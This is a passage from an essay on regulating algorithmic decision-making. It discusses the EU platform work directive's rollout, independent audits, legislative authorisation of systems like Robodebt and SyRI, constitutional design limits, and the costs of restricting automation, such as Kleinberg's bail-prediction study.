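Employment status also determines who has a say. Representatives of self-employed workers can use some of the directive's data protection rights, but the duty to consult before changing a system covers only employees' representatives. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes another gap in German food delivery, where subcontractors, rather than the platform, may employ the riders. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has suggested making platforms employ riders directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher support.

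Nobody can say whether any of this works, because most workers don't have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Unions fear some governments will take the opportunity to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), although under the directive's own terms it is not a valid reason for reducing protection. In the other 23 states, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform until her government writes it into national law.

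Existing law still gives regulators some power. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, so it too will depend on whether that person really decides.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can examine what the company won't show the public. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, compares auditing with the regulation of medicines, where authorities never insisted on knowing exactly how a drug works. They relied on clinical trials, staged approval, monitoring after sale and compensation for people who were harmed. Tran thinks AI governance is moving in the same direction because complex models can't be fully explained. But audits and certificates shift authority to whoever controls the checking, and they can reproduce the opacity they are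 supposed to manage. If the auditor's methods and findings are secret, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

Who pays auditors affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that checked their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than unfairness, but New York's hiring audits share a weakness with Gujarat's old system, since the audited employers commission them.

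An auditor hired by an AI developer might find a dangerous flaw in a model, but would not normally see how a bank using the model treats the applicants it refuses. An audit also does not give those applicants an alternative. It limits the organisation's power only if a bad result has consequences, such as a regulator suspending the system.

### Permission before use

None of these remedies settles who should choose a system's criteria. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a rule for surveillance technology, and a similar rule for benefits software would let elected representatives reject the weights before anyone's income depended on them.

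The vote limits coercion only to the extent that politicians know what they are authorising. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt without hearing about the income averaging, and the Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation while the risk model stayed secret. In both cases, officials used a method that was missing from the description elected politicians had approved. Authorisation therefore requires at least as much disclosure as an audit, and a new vote when the system changes substantially.

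People may also vote badly. Steingrüber and Baum consider Condorcet's jury theorem, which supporters of democracy often cite. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. Voters who have never lived with chronic pain could easily make the same mistake about it. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, but uncertainty about whether one does is one of the main reasons for holding a vote.

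Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts alone or voters alone may not be enough. They divide the task into identifying the relevant considerations, judging how much each one matters, and combining them into a rule, with different people potentially doing each part. For the rule governing the claimant's benefit payments, disabled people could list what makes daily life difficult, doctors could add conditions they had missed, and the legislature could set the weights, so she would know whom to lobby. A court would still have to protect her if the majority decided that her pain should not count.

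### Limits built into the design

Simoncini thinks all such protection comes too late if it starts after engineers have built a system and people rely on it. He wants constitutional values to shape the design from the beginning, and calls this "hybrid" constitutionalism because it would work through both law and technology. His model is European data protection, which began by dealing with violations after they occurred and later required companies to build privacy into their products and make it the default setting. He argues that the next step is protection "by education", in which lawyers would learn how designers build these systems, and engineers would learn to treat transparency, explicability, inclusiveness and non-discrimination as tests of a good design, alongside the constraints of physics and mathematics.

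Software rules can constrain officials as well as help them. Robodebt's designers could have made it impossible to raise a debt from an annual income figure alone. The department would then have had to wait for fortnightly payslips, whatever the minister wanted. That would have protected people who never complained, which is the great advantage of Simoncini's approach.

But the department wanted the averaging, so it would have had no reason to build in such a limit, and could have removed one later unless a court or another outside body had stopped it. Smuha's worry about programmers settling what the law means applies here too, because they would have to turn a word like "dignity" into code. Simoncini offers no evidence that his proposal works, and his model, the duty to build in data protection by design and by default, has a mixed record. The duty did not lead Meta to build a safe design,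 but it allowed the Irish data protection authority to fine the company 265 million euros in 2022, after outsiders had collected the details of about 533 million Facebook users.

Simoncini doesn't claim that education can replace other legal protection. The overseer he worries about is the bank director who drifts into agreeing with a score. Education may be most useful for this director if designers learn to make him form his own view first.

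### What the limits would cost

Decisions made without an automated system are often worse. Wang and colleagues present this argument fairly before they criticize it. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. Written rules sort people by crude cut-offs, and interest groups can lobby for special treatment. Officials seldom test whether the rules achieve their purpose.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to simulate letting an algorithm decide who went to jail before trial. Depending on the goal, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Jailing people is one of the most coercive things a government can do, so a ban on prediction meant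 to limit coercion could increase it by leaving more people in jail.

In the simulation, the algorithm made the decisions. Real judges can overrule it, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment when judges used risk scores in sentencing. Getting the full benefit might therefore mean taking the decision away from judges, which would leave defendants with less chance of being heard. But the figures are a good reason to require a system's opponents, as well as its developers, to say what would happen without it.

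The remedies also differ in who bears their drawbacks. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis and gets a worse one from a doctor has at least chosen that risk herself, whereas a ban makes the choice for everyone. A burden of proof does the least harm where a system is good, because its owner can produce the evidence.

Legislators can also limit automation only for decisions that go against the person affected. Germany's data protection act, for example, lets insurers automate a decision on a claim if they grant what the customer asked for. A bail system could work the same way, releasing low-risk defendants automatically and sending everyone else to a judge. This would keep some of the gain in Kleinberg's simulation, and the software could never send anyone to jail by itself. However, the judge would know before opening each file that the defendant had not been released automatically.
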